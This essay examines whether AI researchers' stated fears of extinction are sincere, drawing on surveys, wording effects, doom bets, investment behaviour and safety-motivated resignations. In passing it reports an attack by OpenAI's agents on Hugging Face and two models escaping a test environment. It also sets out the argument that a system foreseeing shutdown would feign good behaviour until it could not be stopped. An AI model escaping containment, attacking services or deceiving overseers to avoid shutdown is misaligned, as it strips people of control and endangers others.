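Fear of AI was much more fashionable in 2023 than in 2016. Yet Katja Grace (2025) reports in *FAQ*, an article defending the methods of the surveys she leads, that the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in both years. If researchers had taken up the belief because it had begun to impress people, the figure should have risen. The result counts equally against the view that better AI systems persuaded researchers, because the systems improved enormously over the same years. The comparison is rough because the 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at two venues and the 2023 survey to researchers who had published at six.

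AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024, and in October 2025 Grace was still describing its results as forthcoming. The survey's title sums up researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which would fit a median risk estimate of either 5 or 20 per cent. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own survey a year earlier had 1,198 more respondents. The answers predate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so they can't show whether it worried researchers.

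### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part in its survey, and they may have been less worried than those who did. If researchers who put the risk at 5 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they could make up a third of the profession but half of the replies, and the profession's median estimate would then be below 5 per cent.

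Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this happened. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction first came up on the third page, probably after many of them had left. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey. People who work on AI safety were probably keener to take part, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

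Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or hardly at all also gave a median of 5 per cent. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to spread alarm about it. They are also unlikely to have been using the belief as a signal to impress others, because they had given the question so little thought.

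Some groups replied less often than others. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84 per cent as likely as average to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. If this group had replied as often as others, the survey results would have been slightly more alarming. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this might explain 10 per cent of refusals, but she thinks that figure is too high.

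Self-selection can matter a great deal. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, attendees answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and their median answer was about 50 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this figure and the survey's partly to who chose to come. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey. AI Impacts avoided the worst of the self-selection by writing to researchers who had not volunteered. Some bias probably remains, but to account for the whole result it would have to be large and affect people with no interest in the subject.

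### How wording changes the answer

People who have hardly thought about a question may invent an answer, and the question can influence what they invent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers for a probability of extinction encourages the idea that AI threatens human existence. A respondent with no opinion might put 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I don't know". This objection applies most to respondents who have hardly thought about the question, and they also supply Grace's best evidence on non-response.

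AI Impacts checks for such effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. The median answer was 10 per cent for a version about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, higher than for the version that covered any cause. Catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than catastrophe from any cause, so the wording must have made a difference. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

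Grace notes a much larger effect in research by Karger and colleagues (2023) for the Forecasting Research Institute, where one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when prompted differently. She replies that a person who really means one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, but many respondents to her survey wrote 10 or 50 per cent, and it would be strange if they all meant something tiny. She is probably right, but a person whose answer can fall so far doesn't have a settled estimate to report. She advises treating the figures as rough.

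Survey answers about "catastrophe" are also hard to interpret, because someone could expect a catastrophe from AI and still think extinction absurd. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10 per cent if nobody adds safeguards. The threshold for catastrophic harm was a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause financial losses that large.

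The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, and the institute corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Anyone who compares what experts say in public with what they say in private therefore has to use the same question both times, or the effect of different wording may be mistaken for the effect of a different audience.

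### What worries researchers most?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided suggesting extinction by asking an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The University College London team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and offered no payment. It analysed 4,260 completed surveys, of which 3,718 included an answer to this question. It sorted the answers by hand and found that 3.4 per cent were about existential risk. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or jobs (7.1 per cent).

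The figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. Answers about alignment and control made up another 4.0 per cent, advanced AI 2.0 per cent, unspecified safety fears 1.6 per cent and human disempowerment 1.0 per cent. Some answers fell into more than one category, so at most about 12 per cent, still a small minority, expressed any of these worries.

This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can think a danger is serious without it being her main worry. She might think extinction has a 5 per cent chance this century and also expect fake news to damage the next election, and if asked for one worry, she could easily name the election. The two surveys would conflict only if most researchers ranked dangers by multiplying how likely they are by how many people they would kill, which few people do.

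The open question is still useful for testing the signalling account. Thousands of researchers had a chance to look far-sighted by bringing up extinction themselves, and about one in thirty did. More of them, 5.1 per cent, said they were most worried about hype, which is a good answer for anyone who wants to look level-headed. They were writing to social scientists, and some may have guessed that this audience would think better of them for mentioning inequality. But the result makes it hard to argue that AI researchers in general profess fear of extinction to impress others.

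Half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1) and much less likely to worry about hype (2 per cent against 10). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that AGI is inevitable thus went with both more fear and more enthusiasm, as one would expect if people first judge how powerful AI will become and then decide how they feel about it.

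The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that it focuses on existential risk. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team says its answers are valuable for showing how researchers see the risks, not for prediction. Grace replies that only 4 per cent of the people UCL invited are in its results, and that UCL dropped a fifth of the completed surveys. The 7.6 per cent response rate UCL reports counts everyone who started the survey. UCL kept completed surveys only if the respondent had ticked a consent form, which would explain the missing fifth. Non-response is therefore a bigger worry for UCL's 3.4 per cent than for AI Impacts' 5 per cent, though it is unclear whether it would raise or lower the figure.

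### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

If arguments produce belief in AI extinction risk, researchers who know the arguments should be more worried than those who don't. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, about 10 per cent of the 1,090 he emailed. He collected no personal information and asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. He did not ask for their p(doom), the probability they give to an AI-caused catastrophe.

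In the survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120 per cent, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Saying that researchers should be concerned seems respectable, and a survey that asked only about that would have exaggerated how worried people are.

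Field also asked how well people knew terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his summary that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better were less likely to think that the risks are overstated (correlation −0.23) or that we can always switch AI off (−0.30). They were hardly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned (0.09).

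Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. His correlations only weakly support this, since a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. They could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, or because newcomers who want to fit in with worried colleagues learn their vocabulary.

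A few safety researchers could also have produced much of the pattern. Ten took part, most from the fellowship that supported the study, but apparently only seven rated the statements, since the group's average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored 2 points higher than everyone else on Field's five-point familiarity scale, and scores typically differed from the average by 1.3 points, the gap between these seven people and the rest would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

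Field's experiment avoids this problem by randomly giving each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got beyond this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, people who would change their minds about extinction after five minutes of reading had probably not thought much about it before.

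Field mentions two famous estimates of p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts it at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Most researchers who answer surveys give much less extreme estimates, but both men may be sincere. A journalist who wants a lively article will look for people like them and ignore the researcher who says 5 per cent, so the extremes of the public debate are poor evidence that having an audience makes people exaggerate.

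### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons to forecast disasters, first alone and then in teams. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. The median specialist put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants read one another's explanations and held discussions for months, with prizes for persuasive explanations, but the gap barely narrowed.

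The organisers couldn't pay anyone for correctly forecasting extinction, so they also rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast. This gave participants a reason to understand the other side, so ignorance of the other side's views is a less likely cause of the disagreement. Conformity within the tournament can't explain the disagreement, because people who wanted to agree with their new team-mates would have moved their forecasts closer together.

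But participants also cared what people outside the tournament thought. A specialist in AI risk who cut her estimate to 0.4 per cent would have had to explain it at work, and a superforecaster who said 20 per cent might have worried about his reputation for sober judgement. The two groups also moved in different social circles. About 42 per cent of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists took AI risk seriously long before 2022, so the organisers may have recruited worried specialists because they were easier to find. Effective altruists could also have taught the specialists arguments that the superforecasters heard only later.

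The institute later ran the adversarial collaboration between worried specialists and sceptics. The two sides' probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 differed by more than a factor of a hundred. But when the organisers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried side said 40 per cent and the sceptics 30. Signalling does not easily explain the sceptics' answer, because people who dismissed the danger to look sensible would probably not have said 30 per cent. Much of the dispute seems to be about how quickly AI could become dangerous and what should count as a catastrophe.

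Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' judgement of the pace of AI a little less, but solving olympiad problems is very different from causing human extinction, and the specialists were badly wrong too.

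Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of a different panel. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. If superforecasters dismissed the danger mainly to seem hard-headed, one might expect them to keep playing down AI's abilities. They seem to have followed the evidence instead, at least on questions where someone will soon check the answer.

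### Employers and funders

People's concern could also depend on who pays them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and in universities both gave median estimates of at least 5 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI and to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent compared with 4 per cent). This is consistent with their having a career interest in reassuring people, but complaining about hype does little to promote their own industry. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, but the industry average seems to be based on only 14 people.

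The pattern changes when researchers at the leading companies are separated from the rest of industry. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 prominent researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company staff that such automation would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may believe in explosive growth because they own shares in their employer, because they see unreleased models, or because people who already expected it had more reason to apply for their jobs. Interviews with 25 people can't separate these explanations.

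Researchers' subjects may matter as well as their employers. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, the highest estimates came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. They put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Money is an unlikely explanation, because a mathematics professor's salary does not normally depend on AI risk. Regard for intelligence could explain the estimates, as could Hanson's suggestion that mathematical minds find the extinction argument natural. But since all three work at the same university, the most likely explanation may be that they have discussed the risk with each other.

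The table shows which comparisons the main studies allow.

| Study | By employer | By knowledge or interest | By dependence on safety funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Median of at least 5 per cent in both industry and universities | Median of 5 per cent even among people who had thought little about it | None |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Company staff likelier to say the public worries too much | More existential worry among those who think general AI inevitable | None |
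| Field | Safety researchers much more worried, but very few of them | Weak link between knowing the terms and concern | None |
| 2022 tournament | None | Specialists about eight times as high as superforecasters | None |

The last column is the most relevant to the charge that experts say what they are paid to say. Safety researchers are more worried than others, but selection and knowledge explain this at least as well as money or signalling. None of these studies compares people who depend on safety funding with equally knowledgeable people who don't. Professors with permanent posts who study the risk without outside grants would make a useful comparison group.

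Nor has any of them compared experts' named answers with anonymous ones. That test would not need an unusually large survey. With its 2,778 respondents in 2023, AI Impacts could have detected a difference of about 4 percentage points in the share who put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Some people would refuse to have their names published, so researchers would need to ask for each estimate first, then reveal whether it would be public and let everyone revise it. Any revision, up or down, would be a response to the audience.

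Testing the effect of funding would be harder because there are so few people to ask. About 286 of those respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. Even if exactly half of them had depended on safety funding, the survey could have detected only a gap of about 12 points or more between the two groups.

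## Do people who profess the belief act and bet as if they held it?

In January 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan bet on whether AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan, who thinks the fear of AI is fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If AI has not ended the world by that date, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Nobody could collect winnings after extinction, so Yudkowsky received his money first and can spend it beforehand.

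Under the terms Caplan published on Econlib, he wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to destroy the world.

### What a $100 bet reveals

Let *q* be the chance that Yudkowsky gives to doom by 2030. If he values money in 2030 as much as money today, he receives $100 and expects to pay back 200(1 − *q*), so he gains only if *q* is above 50 per cent. But most people would rather have money sooner. If he discounts future money at a real rate of *r* a year for 13 years, he gains when

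*q* > 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

Yudkowsky took Caplan's money up front and must repay double after 13 years if the world survives. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, (1.02)¹³ is about 1.29, so Yudkowsky gains if he puts the chance of doom above 35 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, (1.055)¹³ is just over 2, so he gains even if he is certain the world will survive. Caplan wrote that he saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent, since at that rate he could double his money without betting.

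Yudkowsky's acceptance therefore doesn't show how likely he thought doom was. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and suggested that its point might be to put two well-known people's predictions on record. Another reader, Silas Barta, objected that the sum was trivial compared with their incomes. Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and that, half in jest, he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help humanity survive. He said the bet was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance", but that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

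A smaller bet mentioned in the same comments is better evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. In 2008 a reader paid him $10, and he agreed to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims and the world survives. Ignoring discounting, he should expect to lose money if he thinks the chance of that outcome is more than 1 per cent. Unless he took the bet just to get the $10, he must have thought either that nobody would build such a machine or that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

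Caplan says nobody else tried to make the same bet for nine years, although Yudkowsky has many followers. Greg Colburn then accepted. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colburn $250. Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Caplan would then double his money in under four years, so the terms are much worse for the pessimist than Yudkowsky's. The table shows how likely each pessimist must think doom is for his bet to pay, treating Colburn's as lasting four years.

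| Real discount rate | Yudkowsky's bet, 13 years | Colburn's bet, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| 2% | Over 35% | Over 46% |
| 5.5% | Any chance | Over 38% |
| 10% | Any chance | Over 27% |
| 20% | Any chance | Any chance |

Unless Colburn badly needed $250, his bet is better evidence of serious pessimism than Yudkowsky's. But the bet is also a way to appear on a well-known economist's blog, which a person might think worth a few hundred dollars whatever he expects from AI.

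The small stakes are equally awkward for Caplan, because if he is sure that the world will survive, he is earning a real return of about 19 per cent a year and should want to lend Colburn far more. One reason not to lend more is that a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. If the borrower does set the money aside, he has nothing extra to enjoy before the end. A large bet of this kind is therefore unattractive to both sides if they are careful.

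### Cowen's challenge

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Tyler Cowen suggested that people who fear AI make a larger investment, spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put is the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable if the market price falls well below that. Cowen recommends puts with a fixed price far below today's market price. These are cheap because they pay only in a crash, and the buyer can keep the rest of her money in shares.

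The journalist Tom Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. He thinks that betting on a market fall would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Tyler Cowen replied that most of the bad scenarios include frightening stages, well before everyone dies, when put options would pay off. He suspects that worriers don't buy them because, deep down, they expect things to turn out reasonably well.

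Whether a worried person should buy a put depends on how likely she thinks extinction is, when she expects it, and whether she thinks markets would crash first. Suppose a one-year put costs 50 cents and would be worth $20 after a crash. Buying it makes money on average if the chance of a crash that year is above 2.5 per cent. The chance of an ordinary crash is 1 per cent, and sellers charge extra for bearing the risk. Anna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and that a crash would come first in half of those cases. This adds about 1 per cent a year to the chance of a crash, for a total of 2 per cent. She would lose money on average, although she is far more pessimistic than most AI researchers. If she expected the same events within five years, the total would be about 3 per cent and she should buy.

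She might buy anyway, as people buy house insurance even though it loses them money on average. But people insure a house because they will need the money after a fire, and a payout a few months before extinction is worth much less.

In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen considered the reply that the end might come too suddenly for anyone to profit from betting on it. He asked how people can know so much now about an event they expect to be so sudden and furtive. He also pointed out that someone who buys put options with her savings and then dies without warning has not had to lower her standard of living.

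The second point is right, but it shows only that buying puts would be harmless, not that it would be useful. The first is weaker, because a sudden end follows from the usual argument for extinction risk. If a capable system foresees that people would switch it off, it has a reason to behave well until they can't. Someone who accepts that argument did not invent the lack of warning to avoid buying puts. But she still owes observers another way to check her view, because by her own account neither the market nor the system's behaviour may provide one.

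### Why worriers own Nvidia shares

Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have given him mostly optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic for the shares, which he didn't. Some recommend options that pay if the stock market rises sharply. He explains that they think AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone. The first belief matters more to most investors, and people who expect only good things from AI share it. For investment purposes, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

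In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air* (Shapira, 2026), Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, puts the chance of doom at 50 per cent. He expects AI to be the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops obeying people, and he recommends owning shares until then.

Shapira's advice to buy AI shares is reasonable even on his own figures. Suppose people have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and AI shares will triple if they do. Shapira should still prefer the shares to cash, because cash would be just as useless to him if everyone died. Someone who rules out extinction should also prefer the shares.

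The table shows why a list of someone's investments is a poor guide to whether she fears extinction.

| What the investor expects | AI shares | Puts that pay in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes people much richer | Rise | Expire worthless |
| AI enriches people, then kills them without warning | Rise until the end | Nobody can cash them in |
| AI causes visible disasters before killing people | Rise, then fall | Pay out before the end |
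| AI disappoints and the bubble bursts | Fall | Pay out |

Cowen's advice best suits the third investor, but it also suits the fourth, who thinks the machines are useless. If a survey found that many people had bought puts, researchers would still have to ask which kind of disaster those people expected.

Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the worried view isn't more clearly distinct from optimism about AI. That is a fair criticism of how worriers explain themselves, but the two beliefs do overlap. Worriers can't set themselves apart from optimists through their investments if the two groups disagree mainly about extinction, which would leave nobody alive to hold investments.

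Investors can trade on AI harms short of extinction. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that fear of AI-assisted hacking has helped CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, more than double its share price in six months. It suggests that adventurous investors who share this fear could also buy contracts that pay out if regional banks default, since hackers often target finance and smaller companies are easier victims. Such trades would test predictions about hacking. A good record on them might make someone's other warnings more credible, but it wouldn't show that the person is right about extinction.

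People who fear AI extinction could also bet on events that would make survival more likely. Suppose a contract pays $1 if governments pass a strict limit on AI, which Anna thinks has a 20 per cent chance. She gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving with the limit and 50 per cent without it, and money is useful to her only if she survives. The contract is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to her, while a dollar she keeps is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. She should pay up to 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or 31 cents, for a contract that someone who gave the limit the same odds but had no fear of AI would value at 20 cents. But someone with no fear of AI who thought the limit had a 31 per cent chance would pay the same price, so observers couldn't tell from the purchase why she made it.

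Optimists rarely face the same demand to bet on their beliefs. Anyone who is sure that AI won't cause a crash could sell Cowen's puts to worried people and keep the premiums. Few people want to do this, because a crash from any other cause would ruin them. Their reluctance doesn't show that they secretly fear AI, and for much the same reason, people who say they are worried but don't buy puts may be sincere.

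### Borrowing and saving

Caplan has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. He thinks people who took their own pessimism seriously obviously would. But suppose Anna can borrow $10,000 for four years at a real rate of 8 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies before she has to repay. She would owe about $13,600. Allowing for the chance that she never repays it, she expects to pay about $10,900, as if the interest were 2 per cent a year. She still has an 80 per cent chance of owing the full $13,600, and AI may have taken her job by then.

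Massive borrowing makes sense only for people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years. The AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 per cent have almost no reason to borrow this way. Even someone who is nearly certain may want to spend those years trying to prevent the disaster, and creditors would get in the way.

Someone who believes in AI extinction risk can also have good reason to pay into a pension. If Anna's employer adds 50 cents to every dollar she contributes, a 20 per cent chance of dying before she retires lowers the expected value of that $1.50 to $1.20, which is still more than the dollar she gave up. Her contributions show that she doesn't regard doom as certain, but she never claimed that it was.

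The behaviour of savers as a whole might be more revealing. If many people expected AI to kill them soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise real interest rates. People who expected AI to make them rich soon would do the same, because they would have little reason to save. High rates therefore couldn't show whether people were hopeful or afraid, but low rates would suggest that most investors expect neither outcome soon. Shapira appears to find this argument difficult. He called one segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me". But interest rates reflect what all savers expect, and most savers have never professed any fear of AI. Low rates can count against the belief without showing that the people who profess it are insincere.

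In Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk*, a writer who at first doubted that AI risk was so hard to bet on came to agree that it was. People who don't know what will happen or when have very little to bet on. But they can still invest time, for instance by trying to persuade others. Since most people earn far more from work than from investments, the jobs they take and leave should reveal more about their beliefs than their portfolios do.

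### People who left

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. When journalists revealed the arrangement that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

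He has since gained a career stake in the risk. He leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills everyone in one version and not in another. But he could not have counted on any of this when he refused to sign. His sincerity should be judged by what he expected to lose at the time, and few people would risk most of their family's money for an opinion they didn't hold.

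Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested.

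Anyone who leaves gives up shares for the years he won't work. Coxon's sacrifice was unusual because he also gave up the shares for his first half-year, which he could have had by working another two months. Neither he nor Anthropic has said how much the shares were worth, but if he would have received $800,000 in shares for each year of work, he gave up $400,000 for that half-year. That is a lot to give up to leave slightly earlier, though a wealthy man might do it simply to get out of a job he disliked.

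Coxon's remark about having nothing to gain applies only to Anthropic, and he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares may fall if his warning leads governments to restrict the industry, or rise if alarming statements attract investors, as some critics say they do.

His post had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned. He probably didn't resign to get them, because earlier posts of the same kind had drawn far fewer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. A million views is still a lot of attention for a researcher, but an employee who mainly wanted attention could have waited two months to get his shares before resigning.

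He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he was worried about what competition would make it do later. If he had been inventing a scandal to explain his resignation, he would probably have made a more serious accusation.

Other people who left gave up less, or quickly found something as good. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever, who resigned as OpenAI's chief scientist the same month, founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, but he was 75, already wealthy, and had won the Turing Award. They may have been as sincere as Kokotajlo, but their departures are weaker evidence of it.

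Signing a letter usually requires even less sacrifice. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories kept their jobs. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so junior engineers at those companies had little reason to fear losing their jobs for signing.

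Many signatories presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed down. This makes the letter somewhat better evidence than the 2023 statement, which asked for nothing so specific. But no individual signatory risked much, because one signature hardly affected whether the government would act. A limit that applied to every company might also protect the leading ones from new rivals, and their shares could then rise.

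### People who stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. He did not resign when Coxon did, but he afterwards said publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Lichtenberg specifies that Hubinger meant a concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

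Whether someone worried about extinction should work at an AI company depends less on how worried she is than on whether her work makes the danger larger or smaller. Working at one therefore doesn't prove that her worry is insincere, though many people take it as proof. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and thinks her own work could change it by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives on average. This gives her a very strong reason to stay if she thinks she makes AI safer, and an equally strong reason to leave if she thinks she makes it more dangerous. Raising her estimate to 40 per cent wouldn't change which of these reasons applies to her.

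An engineer's salary and valuable shares may influence whether she thinks her job does good. Nobody can measure an effect of one in a million, and she would like to believe that hers is good. This is motivated reasoning about the effect of her job, and it could happen to someone whose fear of AI is genuine.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years, mainly because its leaders had made it hard to publish security research. In *Career Update* (2025), he explains why he chose Anthropic over starting a non-profit, which several funders had shown interest in, or looking for a university post. He thought he could do the most good where people were training large models, because he could influence the models before release. He also considered himself better at technical work than at advising others, and he could leave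 a company after two months without wasting donors' money.

After more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic's staff, Carlini thought they cared about the same safety problems as he did, but he wrote that one should never trust a company completely. He joined with a plan to stay for a year and then reconsider. He didn't expect fully general AI within two or three years, and said he should rethink his decision to join if that began to look possible.

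Carlini first wrote about his fears in the week between two jobs. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), he explains that he went to a dinner at OpenAI in 2019 to argue that the company was being unreasonably cautious about an early language model. The model did no harm, but he later decided that the people who worried about its successors had been right. He now feared large-scale fraud, surveillance and unemployment. He thought extinction was less likely than any of these but refused to dismiss it.

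Carlini's account fits his choice well, since someone who mainly fears fraud and surveillance has no reason to avoid every AI company, and his skills can help make their models harder to abuse. It is less clear how well he has kept to his plan. He seems to have stayed beyond the year, as in 2026 Willison, a programmer and blogger, relayed a report that Carlini was to meet American officials with two of Anthropic's managers. He may have reconsidered and found good reasons to stay, though people also tend to find reasons to stay in jobs they like.

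Carlini's essay was a mild risk to his reputation because he had represented the unworried side. It may also have pleased his new colleagues. But if he had only wanted to please them, he could have announced his move and left out the warning that readers should never trust a company completely.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports the explanation Coxon gave in his resignation post for why believers go on building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it well but thought that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He also said that executives and senior researchers choose mild words in the press to sound sensible and admit to greater fear in private. If this is true, having an audience leads them to understate their fear, whereas signalling explanations usually suppose that it leads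 people to exaggerate. This is the testimony of one man who had just quit, but it agrees with the earlier report that concern inside these companies is usually genuine.

### When believers accuse executives of posing

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the people most convinced that AI will kill everyone, but they think some executives who say so don't fully believe it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask how anybody could expect AI to end the world and still build it. They accept that money is part of the answer, since a researcher may think that OpenAI will destroy the world whether or not she works there, and that she might as well be well paid in the meantime.

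They don't think this explains most of the behaviour. People in the industry have grown used to risks that engineers elsewhere would never accept. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calmly discusses his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below one in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's company would need to be at least 10,000 times safer to meet that standard.

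Yudkowsky and Soares offer a signalling explanation for why some executives said in 2015 that AI would end the world. They suspect these executives had heard the arguments and worried about looking stupid to some of their friends if they dismissed them. Saying that AI would end the world could make the executives sound visionary, and joking about it could make them seem unafraid. It could also bring them attention and tens of millions of dollars from donors who believed the claim more sincerely. Yudkowsky and Soares say the executives showed no sign of grief or horror.

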